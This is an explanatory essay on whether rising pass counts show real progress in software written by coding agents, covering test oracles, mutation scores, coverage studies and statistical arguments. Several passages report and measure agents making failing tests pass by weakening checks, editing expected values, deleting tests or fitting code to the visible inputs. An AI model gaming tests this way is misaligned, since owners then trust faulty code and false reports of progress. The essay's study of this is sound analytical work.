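# Rising counts of passing tests as a measure of progress in AI-built software

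## Tests, pass counts and the ways a count can rise

Software testing means running a program to find out whether it does what its makers intended. Programmers have long automated much of this work. An automatic test is a small program that runs part of the main program and reports a pass or a failure. Programmers collect a project's tests in a test suite and run them again after each change. A small project may have a few dozen tests, while the developers of a web browser may use about two million.

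Coding agents are AI models that edit files, run programs and tests, and continue from the results with little human help. They now write both programs and the tests that check them. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 128,018 active code repositories, between 22% and 29% of which showed traces of such agents by February 2026. When an agent works unattended for days, its owner is most likely to look at the pass count, which is the number of tests the program passes. Whether a rising count means better software depends on where the tests came from and what made the number go up.

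### What a test consists of

A test has an input, an action and an expected result. Suppose a shop gives 10% off orders of 100 or more. A test might run the pricing code on an order of 200 and expect 180. The line that compares the actual result with the expected one is called the assertion, or check. A test without an assertion passes unless the code crashes. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim point out in *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) that such a test executes the code but never establishes whether the output is correct.

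Suppose the shop's code has a bug and gives the discount only on orders above 100 (`total > 100`), when the rule also covers orders of exactly 100 (`total >= 100`). The code handles orders of 50 and 200 correctly, so tests of them pass. An order of exactly 100 costs 100 when it should cost 90. A test that expects 90 would fail and expose the bug. But if whoever wrote the test ran the code, saw 100 and entered that as the expected result, the test would pass even though the expected result is wrong. The test would then fail when somebody fixed the code, so the fix would lower the pass count by one.

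Testers call the source of a test's expected result an oracle. It is often a specification, a written or understood statement of what the program should do. The shop's rule is one, and it gives 90 without reference to the code. The discount test that expects 100 instead uses the faulty code as its oracle. A second program that does the same job can also serve. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how sixteen agents at the AI company Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and how he checked it against GCC, an established compiler. The test harness compiled most of the Linux kernel with GCC and the remaining files with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in those remaining files.

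Copying a program's output into a test as the expected result is a respectable way to record what the code does, so that a programmer can rewrite the code and find out at once whether its behaviour has changed. In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers demonstrates the technique on a badly written function that seems to strip web-page tags from text. Feathers writes a test with a dummy expected value, runs it, reads the function's real output in the failure message, and pastes that output into the test, which then passes. Feathers says explicitly that such tests don't show whether the behaviour is right. It is therefore a mistake to add them to a pass count and read the total as progress towards a specification.

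Coverage is one measure of how thoroughly a suite tests a program. It is the share of the code's lines or branches (the alternative paths at each decision) that run when the tests run. A line counts as covered once any test executes it, even if no test checks the result.

The other measurement is the mutation score, the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. If no test fails, the mutant has usually changed behaviour that no test checks, although some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test could detect them. Programmers also make such changes by hand. *Empirical Characterization Testing* (2025), a programmer's blog post, recommends sabotaging the code once for each assertion in a new test, watching that assertion fail, and then undoing the change. This proves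 that the assertion responds to a change in the code, but not that its expected value is right. The discount test that expects 100, for example, would also fail when the code was sabotaged.

### How a coding agent uses tests

A coding agent consists of a model and software that carries out the model's requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the user's request to the model, which outputs either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the text sent so far, and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model stops requesting tools, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

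Tests suit this cycle because a failing test produces text that the model can act on. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the steps its agent might take when a user types "fix the failing tests": run the suite, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Claude Code can edit any file in the project, which normally includes the test files, so when a test fails it can change either the program or the test.

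Users can also make passing tests the condition for stopping. O'Reilly's *Loop Engineering* describes a command, available in both Claude Code and Codex, that keeps the agent working until it meets a condition such as "all tests in test/auth pass and lint is clean" (lint is an automatic check for style and common mistakes). In Claude Code, a separate small model checks after each turn whether the condition has been met. The model that wrote the code therefore doesn't decide when to stop, but that model may also have written the tests. Carlini, who ran agents in an endless loop, put most of the effort into the tests and the environment around the agents. He warns that if the verifier is not nearly perfect, the model "will solve the wrong problem."

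### Pass count and pass rate

The pass rate is the pass count divided by the number of tests run, and it can fall while the count rises. If a program passes 80 of 100 tests in March and 400 of 1,000 in April, its count has multiplied by five and its rate has halved, from 80% to 40%. Neither figure is enough to tell whether the program got better. The 900 added tests may cover features that nobody had tested before, in which case the 80% overstated how much of the program worked and the 40% is more accurate.

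The same effect occurs in large public projects. Ladybird, a web browser under development, tracks its score on the Web Platform Tests, a shared suite for browsers. Ladybird (2025) reported 111,431 new passing subtests (the individual checks inside a test file) for October, and explained that most of the increase came from an update that added 100,751 subtests to the suite. At least 10,680 of the new passes must therefore have come from something other than the added subtests. For November, Ladybird (2025) reported a gain of 7,497. A chart of the raw count would make October look like a month of about fifteen times as much progress as November.

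The counting method also affects the result, even on a single suite. Servo, another browser engine, publishes a score in which each test file is worth at most one point, and a file with subtests earns the fraction of them that pass. Servo's *Test Suite Score* notes that another site, wpt.fyi, gives equal weight to files and subtests. If a suite had two files, one with 98 subtests that all pass and one with a single check that fails, Servo's method would give 50%, while a plain tally of the checks would give 98 of 99, or about 99%.

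Both figures describe only behaviour that somebody wrote a test for. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) reports on a version of `less`, a utility for paging through text, that passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests (99.7%) while eleven command-line options went unused.

### Ways a count can rise

Suppose a suite of 100 tests, of which 80 pass. The table shows what several different changes would do to the figures.

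| Change | Passing | Total | Pass rate | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 100 | 80% | none |
| A fix or new feature makes 5 failing tests pass | 85 | 100 | 85% | better |
| 20 more tests of behaviour already checked | 100 | 120 | 83% | none |
| 20 tests copied from the program's current output | 100 | 120 | 83% | none |
| Checks weakened or removed in 5 failing tests | 85 | 100 | 85% | none |
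| 5 failing tests deleted | 80 | 95 | 84% | none |

Fixing the code and weakening the checks produce the same pass count and pass rate. Deleting failing tests raises only the rate, but an agent that deletes five failing tests and adds five easy ones raises both.

The most innocent way for a count to rise without the software improving is for new tests to check behaviour that is already tested. Tests for orders of 200, 300 and 400 all follow the same path through the discount code, so passing all three establishes little more than passing one. Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 merged pull requests (proposed changes that the project accepted) in 391 Java repositories and found that agents tend to enlarge test suites. Within the same repository and for changes of equal size, pull requests with agent involvement were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add a test than those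 without, and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one. There is nothing wrong with adding tests, but when a suite gains tests faster and loses fewer, its pass count will rise at almost any quality of code.

A new test may also check very little from the start. Banik and colleagues classified 86,156 sets of changes to test files from agent-authored pull requests and found weak or no explicit checks in 80.2% of them. Their "weak" class includes tests that only confirm that a result exists. The figure probably overstates the problem, because the classification looked only at added lines, and a file may have good checks elsewhere. In newly created files, where every line is an added line, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Milanese and colleagues looked only at whether a new test had any explicit check, and found none in 6.4% of the tests from agent-supported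 pull requests, compared with 10.6% of those from developers alone. So most agent-written tests, at least in those Java projects, do check something, but it is harder to establish how useful those checks are.

People worry most about pass counts that rise because checks were weakened. Milanese and colleagues cite earlier observations of agents that made failing tests pass by editing the expected values or deleting the tests. In their own data, modified tests rarely lost every explicit check. This happened to 0.79% of the tests modified in agent-supported pull requests and 0.49% of those modified in other pull requests. Some of these cases may be harmless, with the checks moved to another function. The measure also misses edited expected values, and Milanese and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

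A count can also stay up when it ought to fall. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents update tests after code changes, calls a test "stale" if it still passes but no longer meaningfully checks the new behaviour. If the shop moves its threshold from 100 to 150, the test on an order of 200 still passes but doesn't show whether the new threshold works. Milanese and colleagues summarise a benchmark study in which three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on stale ones, which produce no failures for the agents to act on.

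### Counts that can only go up

Many projects refuse any change that breaks a passing test. Jane Street's *Making never break the build scale* credits Graydon Hoare, the creator of the Rust programming language, with a strict version called the "Not Rocket Science Rule", which is to automatically maintain a repository that never fails its tests. Carlini adopted a similar safeguard late in the compiler project, after the agents began breaking existing functions each time they added a new one.

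The rule has a simple consequence for the pass count. Write P₀ for the set of tests that pass at the start and Pₙ for the set that pass after n accepted changes. If no accepted change may break a passing test, each set contains the one before it, and so

|P₀| ≤ |P₁| ≤ |P₂| ≤ … ≤ |Pₙ|.

The pass count cannot fall, however good or bad the changes are. Under Hoare's version, every test passes at all times, so the pass rate is always 100% and the pass count equals the number of tests in the suite.

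*The Not Rocket Science Rule Of Software Engineering* (Aitchison, 2022), a message to a software mailing list, describes a further refinement from a system called Aegis, which requires each change to include a new test that fails before the change and passes after it. The count then rises by at least one with every accepted change, so 300 changes guarantee at least 300 more passes. This requirement rules out some tests. If the shop used to charge full price on everything, a test that expects 100 for an order of 100 would already have passed before the discount code was added, so Aegis would not accept it as the new test. But if the pricing function is itself new, the same test fails at first because there is nothing to run, passes afterwards, and is accepted.

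These rules keep tested behaviour from decaying while many people or agents change the code, but they also protect mistakes. Once the wrong discount test is in the suite, a change that corrects the code breaks a passing test, and the rule blocks the change until somebody corrects the test as well. If agents may edit tests, the rules guarantee only that tests with the same names still pass, because an agent can weaken the check inside a test without renaming it.

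### When each new pass is a requirement met

The count of passing tests measures progress best when the suite is fixed and was written by other people. Nobody can then raise the count by adding tests, copying outputs or loosening checks, so it rises only when the program's behavior changes. If the tests correctly reflect the requirements, and the code does not merely cater to the particular inputs they use, each new pass means the program now meets a requirement it did not meet before.

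Some tests on such a suite take more work to pass than others. Ladybird (2025) reported a gain of only 3,455 subtests for June, which the project attributed to having already passed the easy ones. The small problems that remained often took more work to fix. The count on a fixed suite can therefore rise more slowly even when work continues at a steady pace, while a growing suite can produce a rapid rise with very little work.

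An outside test suite is also useful when the number of passing tests should stay the same. In early 2026 Ladybird's developers replaced part of the browser's JavaScript engine with a Rust version that coding agents had translated from C++. Kling (2026), who directed the agents through hundreds of small prompts, chose those components partly because test262, a large JavaScript test suite, covered them extensively. Ladybird (2026) reported no regressions across 52,898 test262 tests and 12,461 of the project's own, and output byte-for-byte identical to the C++ version's. The C++ version thus served as a second oracle that predated the translation.

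## What theory says a passing test can show

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, famously wrote in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He reasoned that testing could establish that a program is right only by trying every possible input, which would probably take millions of years even for a simple program on the fastest machine. Testers can try only a sample, which covers a negligible fraction of the cases and will miss whole classes of critical ones.

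Dijkstra's lecture *On the reliability of programs* calculates how long it would take to test every possible multiplication on his university's computer. The computer multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers, and there are 2⁵⁴ such pairs. At 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) multiplications a second, trying each pair once would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or roughly 30,000 years.

The remark applies to black-box testing, in which the tester doesn't look at how the program works. Dijkstra's remedy was to study the program's structure and reason from it that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. A tester who has read the shop's discount code, and knows that it makes one comparison and one multiplication, needs to try only a few orders around the threshold, including one of exactly 100. Without reading the code, the tester can't rule out a special case for orders of 7,312. The owner of an agent-built program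 who looks only at the pass count can't rule out such special cases either.

Even black-box tests can sometimes prove the absence of bugs. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that trying every input can prove a function correct if it has finitely many inputs, and that passing tests prove the absence of bugs for the inputs they cover. Both proofs depend on the expected results being right.

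### Conditions for a conclusive test suite

Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that properly structured tests can demonstrate that a program has no errors, which seems to contradict Dijkstra's remark of five years earlier. Their theorem concerns test criteria, which are rules for choosing tests, such as "run every line at least once". Zhu, Hall and May's survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997) describes the two properties that a criterion needs. It is *reliable* if all the suites that satisfy it give the same verdict on the program. It is *valid* if, whenever the program is wrong, at least one suite that satisfies it fails.

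Suppose that a criterion is both valid and reliable, and that a suite satisfying it passes even though the program is wrong. Because the criterion is valid, some other suite that satisfies it must fail. But all suites that satisfy a reliable criterion give the same result, so the suite that passed must also fail. This is a contradiction, so the program is correct.

The shop's faulty code, which denies the discount to orders of exactly 100, shows why the theorem is hard to use. The criterion "one order below 100 and one above" is reliable, because every such suite passes, but it isn't valid, because none can reveal the fault. "Any two orders" is valid, because one of the two may be 100, but it isn't reliable, because most pairs pass. "An order of exactly 100 and any other order" has both properties, but a tester would choose it only after suspecting a fault at the boundary. If the code went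 wrong on orders above a million instead, the criterion would no longer be reliable.

Zhu and colleagues cite two results that ended hopes of applying the theorem directly. Howden found in 1976 that no computable criterion meets both requirements. Weyuker and Ostrand found in 1980 that, for any given program, every criterion meets at least one of them. This is because a criterion too weak to expose a program's errors is still reliable, since every suite that satisfies it passes. An unbroken run of passes can therefore come from a correct program or from a faulty one whose tests cannot catch its faults.

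Researchers then asked a more modest question, which was when a suite is thorough enough for testing to stop. In 1986 Weyuker proposed properties that any sensible standard of adequacy should have. An empty suite is never adequate. Every program has some adequate suite, and a suite can be adequate without trying every input. Adding tests to an adequate suite leaves it adequate. Weyuker also held that testing a program's components adequately does not amount to testing the whole program adequately. This matters for agents that build software piece by piece and test each piece separately, because even ten thousand passes on the pieces are weak evidence that the pieces work together.

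Zhu and Hall later added a law of diminishing returns: the more a program has already been through, the less a given batch of tests can add. In symbols, write C(t | d) for the adequacy that a batch t adds to an existing suite d. If suite c is part of suite d, then

C(t | c) ≥ C(t | d).

The pass count has no such property. The ten-thousandth pass raises it by one, exactly as the first did.

### Who supplies the right answer

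A test suite may have a thorough choice of inputs and still have wrong expected results. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys work on this problem. It compares real oracles, which are the means of judging whether a program's behaviour is right, with a "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. An unsound oracle can accept a wrong program (a false pass), and an incomplete one can reject a correct program (a false fail).

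Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the kind of oracle they dealt with.

| Oracle | Source of the expected result | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | a formal specification | 317 |
| Derived | an earlier version, a second program, documentation or past runs | 245 |
| Implicit | general knowledge, for example that a program should not crash | 76 |
| None that a machine can apply | usually a person's judgement | 56 |

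The figures measure what researchers study, and industry practice is different. According to Barr and colleagues, most testers in industry have no formal specification and must check the program's behaviour by hand.

Regression suites, which programmers rerun to check whether a change has broken anything, are classed as derived oracles. They assume that the previous version was right, which is reasonable when a change is meant to preserve existing behaviour. When the requirements change, the old and new oracles must disagree on at least one input, and a suite that still contains the old answer for that input will reject a correct program.

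A second program used to check the first, as GCC was for Anthropic's compiler, is also a derived oracle. Davis and Weyuker called it a pseudo-oracle if somebody had written it independently, for example with a different team or in a different language. They meant it for testing programs that, in Weyuker's words, were "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", so nobody can look up the right output. If two independent versions disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree, they may still share a mistake. Two versions by the same coding agent are less independent than Davis and Weyuker intended.

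Partial checks can help when the exact correct output isn't known. DevelopSense, a software tester's blog, gives the example of the cosine function, whose values lie between −1 and 1. A tester who doesn't know the cosine of 72 still knows that 4.2 is wrong. Testers can also check relations between runs of a program. For a function that computes eˣ, the results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1. This check catches many faults, but a program that computed 2ˣ by mistake would also pass.

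People can miss errors when they review checks that a machine proposes. Daikon, a tool that Barr and colleagues describe, runs a program on many inputs and proposes rules that the program's behaviour never broke. Some of those rules are wrong because they hold only for the inputs tried. In one experiment with Java programs, people misclassified half of the incorrect rules. A person who approves an agent's list of expected results has a similar task.

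In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) reworked the older theory of testing to include the oracle explicitly. They show that passing a test guarantees the program is correct on that test only if the oracle is sound for it, a condition testers often leave out. They consider sound oracles rare in practice. Many oracles check only part of what a program does. For example, a test of the shop's checkout that checks the price but not the stock level could still pass if the order removed the wrong item from stock.

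They also suggest that adding more assertions to the code may sometimes find faults with less effort than writing more tests. An owner who watches the pass count would not see that improvement, because adding a stock check to an existing test leaves the count unchanged, or lowers it by one if the check exposes a fault.

### How much one more pass is worth

Theorems about certainty are of little use to an owner who wants to know how much more to trust a program after another hundred passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer once the assumptions are explicit. It needs three numbers:

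- p is the chance, before any tests, that the program is correct.
- q is the chance that a faulty program passes one independent test.
- c is the chance that a fault comes from a misreading that all the tests share.

Assume also that a correct program passes every test, so that there are no false fails.

A correct program then passes n tests with probability 1. A faulty program can pass them in two ways. With probability c, whoever wrote the tests misread the specification in the same way as whoever wrote the code, and all n tests pass however many there are. With probability 1 − c, the tests are able to catch the fault. Each of them misses it with probability q, and all n miss it with probability qⁿ. Together,

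P(n passes | faulty) = c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

Bayes' rule divides the probability of "correct, and passed" by the total probability of "passed":

P(correct | n passes) = p / (p + (1 − p)(c + (1 − c)qⁿ)).

The table gives the result for p = 0.5 and q = 0.4. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements.

| Passes | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
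| 1 | 71% | 66% | 59% | 50% |
| 2 | 86% | 75% | 63% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| no limit | 100% | 83% | 67% | 50% |

If the tests share no misreadings with the code, a handful of passes is enough for near certainty. With c = 0.2, the first pass raises the chance of correctness from 50% to about 66%, but no number of passes raises it above about 83%, because qⁿ approaches zero as n grows and the formula approaches p / (p + (1 − p)c). With c = 1, as when tests are copied from the program's own output, the formula reduces to p and the passes provide no evidence of correctness.

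The ceiling is easier to see in odds, the chance of "correct" divided by the chance of "faulty". A run of n passes multiplies the odds by 1 / (c + (1 − c)qⁿ), which can never exceed 1/c. With c = 0.2, passing tests can multiply the odds by at most five, however many there are. Halving c to 0.1 would raise the ceiling on the probability of "correct" from 83% to 91%, while adding more tests of the old kind would leave it at 83%.

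In the shop example, one model might misread "100 or more" as "above 100" in both the code and the test. A second model or a person may read the rule correctly, so tests from another source tend to have a lower c. Researchers have begun running experiments to find out how large c is when the same model writes both the code and the tests.

The other number, q, depends on how readily a fault causes a failure. *Using testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino, 1995) defines a program's testability as the chance that it will fail if it contains a fault, which corresponds here to 1 − q. After a given run of passes, high testability implies a high probability that the program is correct, because a fault that causes failures on most inputs would probably have caused one by then.

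Real faults differ a good deal in how easily tests miss them, so the formula, which uses one q for all of them, is too optimistic. Suppose half of the catchable faults make every test fail, while the other half slip past each test with probability 0.8. The average is still 0.4. If q were 0.4 for every fault, only about one faulty program in 10,000 would survive ten tests. In the mixed case, about one in 19 does. The early tests catch the conspicuous faults, and further tests of the same sort are likely to miss those that remain.

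The formula applies to a program finished before the tests ran, but a coding agent can read a failing test and edit the code until it passes. The test will then pass whether the agent repaired the fault or only handled the one input in the test. For tests that the agent can see, q may therefore be close to 1, which would make each pass weak evidence that the code is correct.

### Passing tests as a sample of real use

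The owner of a large program often has more use for an estimate of its failure rate than for the chance that it is completely correct. As Dijkstra explained in his lecture, if a program has N components and each is right with probability p, the probability that the whole program is right is about pᴺ. A program with a thousand components that are each 99.9% likely to be right has about a 37% chance of having no faults. If even one test fails because of a real fault in the program, we already know that the program is not completely correct.

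Statistics offers a simple answer, the rule of three, for tests that are a random sample of real use. Let θ be the chance that the program fails on a randomly chosen use. The chance that n independent uses all succeed is (1 − θ)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on θ, set that chance equal to 5% and solve:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

θ ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the fact that ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ when θ is small. So 300 tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about 1%, and 3,000 bound it at about 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above the bound would have failed at least once in at least 95% of such samples. It doesn't mean that the program has a 95% chance of being within the bound. That chance would again depend on a prior probability.

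This bound on the failure rate is modest for the amount of testing it takes. A service that handles a million requests a day and fails on 0.1% of them fails a thousand times a day. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million requests, its owner would need to run three million random requests without a failure.

Even the modest bound doesn't apply to most test suites, because nobody drew their inputs at random from real use. Zhu and colleagues call random testing representative only if its inputs follow the distribution that the software will meet in operation. A programmer or an agent instead picks inputs that come to mind. If 300 hand-picked tests all use orders below 100, none of them tests the discount, even if half of the shop's customers spend more. Random inputs don't justify the bound either if they differ from those in real use. Some testers have fed randomly generated programs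 to an AI-built compiler. This method can find many faults, but the programs are unlike the ones people write, so the failure rate on them isn't the rate users would see.

Repeating a test doesn't enlarge the sample if the code hasn't changed and behaves the same way on every run, so running one test 300 times yields one observation. A suite of 1,000 tests that runs every night for a month produces 30,000 passes but at most 1,000 distinct observations. If the code changed during the month, the early passes are evidence about a different program. When a random test fails and the agent repairs the fault, the tester needs a fresh sample, because the agent has fitted the code to the old one.

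The derivation also assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If it detects only a fraction d of them, the bound becomes 3/(nd). If it misses half the failures, for example, 300 passing tests support a bound of 2% instead of 1%. When the code and the tests share a misreading, d is zero for the resulting failures and there is no bound on them.

Hand-picked tests are better at finding faults. Suppose that one order in 5,000 is for exactly 100. A random sample of 300 orders has about a 94% chance of including none of them and so missing the shop's fault, while a tester who thinks to check the boundary finds it at once. The rule of three holds here, since the program fails on only 0.02% of orders, well within the 1% bound. But the rule only limits how often failures happen, not how much harm each one does, so Dijkstra's objection that sampling misses critical cases still applies.

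Some researchers have doubted that tests can serve as statistical samples. An abstract for a US research grant on "probable correctness", listed in the database Grantome, calls the approach suspect because its assumptions about independence and distribution do not hold. It concludes that there is no valid theoretical basis for predicting software quality from test results. That conclusion is fair for an ordinary test suite, but too sweeping where operators can record real requests and replay a random selection of them.

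### Counting new failures instead of passes

Reliability engineers have an older way to track progress. They record how fast new failures turn up during testing. *Choosing Tests*, a set of university lecture notes, describes the procedure. The testers work out the software's operational profile, meaning how often each kind of use occurs, and generate test data to match it. They run the tests and measure the execution time between failures. A reliability growth model then fits a curve to these times and extrapolates it.

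A well-known example is the model that Amrit Goel and Kazuhira Okumoto published in 1979. It assumes that the program starts with an expected number of faults a, that each fault has the same chance b of showing itself per unit of testing time, and that programmers remove each fault at once without adding new ones. New failures then arrive at a rate proportional to the number of faults left. The expected number found by time t is

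m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)),

and the rate of new failures at that time is ab·e^(−bt). With a = 100 and b = 0.1 per week, the model gives these expected values:

| Weeks of testing | Faults found | Faults left | New failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 63 | 37 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 86 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 95 | 5 | 0.5 |

The testers don't know a and b, so they estimate them from the recorded failures. They can then calculate, for instance, that after 30 weeks the program has about a 62% chance of getting through the next week of testing without a failure.

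Many teams add one test for every fault they fix. If the software is improving as Goel and Okumoto assumed, the number of these tests rises quickly at first and then levels off, because fewer faults remain to be found. If the number keeps rising at the same pace, the team is still finding new faults as fast as before. A steady rise may be harmless when the tests are for new features, so an owner has to know why each test was written before interpreting the trend.

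In *A position paper on Software Reliability*, Dijkstra called software reliability, as he understood it, "not a very fruitful notion". He held that a programmer has done a decent job only when the program is flawless, not when it works properly most of the time. Few owners of large programs can hold them to that standard, but there are also objections to reliability models that don't depend on it.

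Some faults are more likely to show than others. Suppose a program has 100 faults, of which 50 each show at a rate of 0.5 per week and the other 50 at a rate of 0.01. After ten weeks, new failures have dropped from about 25 a week to 0.6, and the curve of total faults found looks nearly flat. Testers have found about 54 faults, leaving 46. If testing resembles real use, those 46 cause few failures, so the low failure rate is real. But an estimate of the remaining faults based on the flattened curve would be far too low.

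The testing often doesn't resemble real use, though. A team that runs the same suite every week will stop finding new failures once the program passes it, whatever state the rest of the program is in. Use can also change after release. *Choosing Tests* describes how American interstate highways, designed for travel between cities, filled with commuters because they let people live far from work. Software that makes a task easier can likewise attract uses that were rare when the team measured the operational profile.

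The assumption of perfect repair fits agent-built software especially badly. Fixes sometimes introduce new faults, and an agent usually adds features while it fixes existing faults, so the number of faults doesn't fall steadily from a fixed starting point. If the agent in the first example added five faults a week through new code, the number left would settle at 50, where testing also finds five a week, instead of falling towards zero. The team would keep fixing five faults a week, and with one new test per fix, its count of passing tests would rise by 260 a year.

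## Measurements of coverage, mutation scores and suite size

Nobody can count the faults left in a program, so programmers judge a test suite by things they can count: how much code it runs, how many mutants it catches, and how many tests it has. The shop's discount code is short enough to work through by hand. With its fault, it reads:

```
def price(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
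    return total
```

One test checks that an order of 50 costs 50, and another checks that an order of 200 costs 180. Together they run every line and take both branches of the `if`, so line coverage and branch coverage are both 100%. Both tests pass, but neither detects that an order of exactly 100 costs 100 instead of 90.

The table covers three mutants of this program. It gives the price each version charges, and whether the tests catch each mutant before and after somebody adds the wrong test, which expects an order of 100 to cost 100.

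| Version | Order of 50 | Order of 200 | Order of 100 | Two tests catch it | Three tests catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (`total > 100`) | 50 | 180 | 100 | | |
| Comparison reversed (`total < 100`) | 45 | 200 | 100 | yes | yes |
| Discount removed | 50 | 200 | 100 | yes | yes |
| "Above" changed to "or more" (`total >= 100`) | 50 | 180 | 90 | no | yes |

The first two tests catch two of the three mutants, for a mutation score of 67%. The wrong test passes on the original and fails on the third mutant, so it raises the score to 100%. But the third mutant is the correct program, so the suite now accepts the faulty code and rejects the correct code, even though its coverage, mutation score and pass rate are all 100%.

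The right test, which expects 90, cannot raise the score because it fails on the current program. A mutation tool checks whether changes to the program make tests fail, so it needs tests that pass on the original. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen point out in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) that this requirement excludes the tests that expose a bug already in the code. Once somebody fixes the comparison, the right test passes and catches the mutant that reintroduces the bug, and the score is again 100%. The faulty program and the correct one can therefore each have a suite with a perfect score.

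Coverage measures which code the tests run, and the mutation score measures the share of deliberate code changes that make at least one test fail. Neither measure depends on whether the tests' expected values are correct.

### Code that runs without a check

Even where the expected values are right, a test may run far more code than it checks. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a class that keeps a running total, starting at 0. A test adds 6 and checks that the total is even. It runs every line and branch, but it would still pass if the adding method were empty, because the total would stay at 0, which is also even.

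They call a method pseudo-tested if tests run it but none fail when all its code is removed. To find these methods, they replaced the body of one method at a time with a fixed return value and reran the tests that use it. For a method that returns a whole number, they tried 0 and then 1, and counted the method as tested if either version made any test fail. This takes at most two mutants per method, so analyzing a medium-sized project takes only a few hours.

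Among 14 open-source Java projects, the share of pseudo-tested methods depended heavily on the kind of test. In the six projects with unit tests, which each examine a small piece of code, an average of 11% of the methods that ran were pseudo-tested. In the eight with system tests, which run much of the program and compare the end result, the average was 35%, and individual projects ranged from 6% to 71%. LittleProxy's tests ran 45% of its methods, but Niedermayr and colleagues estimate that they effectively tested only 13%. For Apache Commons Lang, a library with thorough unit tests, the two figures were 93% and 91%.

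Some pseudo-tested methods hardly matter, such as those that write log messages. But judging by the methods' names, the researchers rated more than half of the pseudo-tested methods as medium or high severity in 11 of the 14 projects. Tests may still fail if a pseudo-tested method crashes, so they do not necessarily miss every fault in it.

Large agent-built programs often have system tests. Carlini's harness, for example, used the compiler to build a whole operating-system kernel, then tested whether the kernel worked. A success was good evidence about the compiler as a whole but much weaker evidence about any one function inside it.

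Checked coverage applies the same idea to single lines, counting a line only if its result influences a value that an assertion checks. For example, the checkout test that has no assertion on the stock level would leave the stock-keeping lines covered but unchecked. This makes checked coverage harder to inflate than ordinary coverage, although a line still counts as checked when the assertion contains the wrong expected value.

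### Coverage, size and the dispute of 2014

Coverage can include a lot of unchecked code, but it may still be a useful rough guide if suites with more coverage usually catch more faults. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) reported what was then the largest study of the question. It used five Java systems of up to 724,000 lines, each with hundreds or thousands of tests written by its developers. From each system's tests, Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 1,000 random suites of each of several sizes (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on), for a total of 31,000 suites across the five systems. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it caught.

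They expressed the relationship as Kendall's τ, which is 1 if ranking the suites by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by mutants caught, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They also scored each suite in two ways. The raw score is the share of all the program's mutants that the suite caught. The normalised score counts only mutants in code that the suite ran, so a suite gets no credit merely for running more code. These were the figures for statement coverage, which is close to line coverage, before any allowance for size:

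| Project | τ with raw score | τ with normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Bigger suites tend to have more coverage and to catch more mutants, so size alone might explain the correlation between the two. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore compared only suites with the same number of tests, and every correlation fell. For Joda Time it dropped from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI the correlation with the raw mutation score dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. With size held constant, coverage generally correlated moderately with the raw score and weakly with the normalised score. They concluded that low coverage can point to neglected code, but that high coverage does not show that a suite is effective.

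Their data also contain some of the best evidence in favour of counting tests. The correlation between a suite's size and its normalised score ranged from 0.51 to 0.98 across the five projects. But every suite was sampled from one pool of tests that developers had written over years for many different purposes, so an extra test would often check something new. The thousandth test an agent writes for a feature does not come from such a pool, so it may be less likely to check something new.

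At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce presented *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), which reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that developers usually have a single suite to judge, rather than many for the same program, so they took one suite from each of many projects. They found that statement coverage predicted mutation scores better than branch or path coverage did. Adding the number of tests to their statistical model did not improve its predictions.

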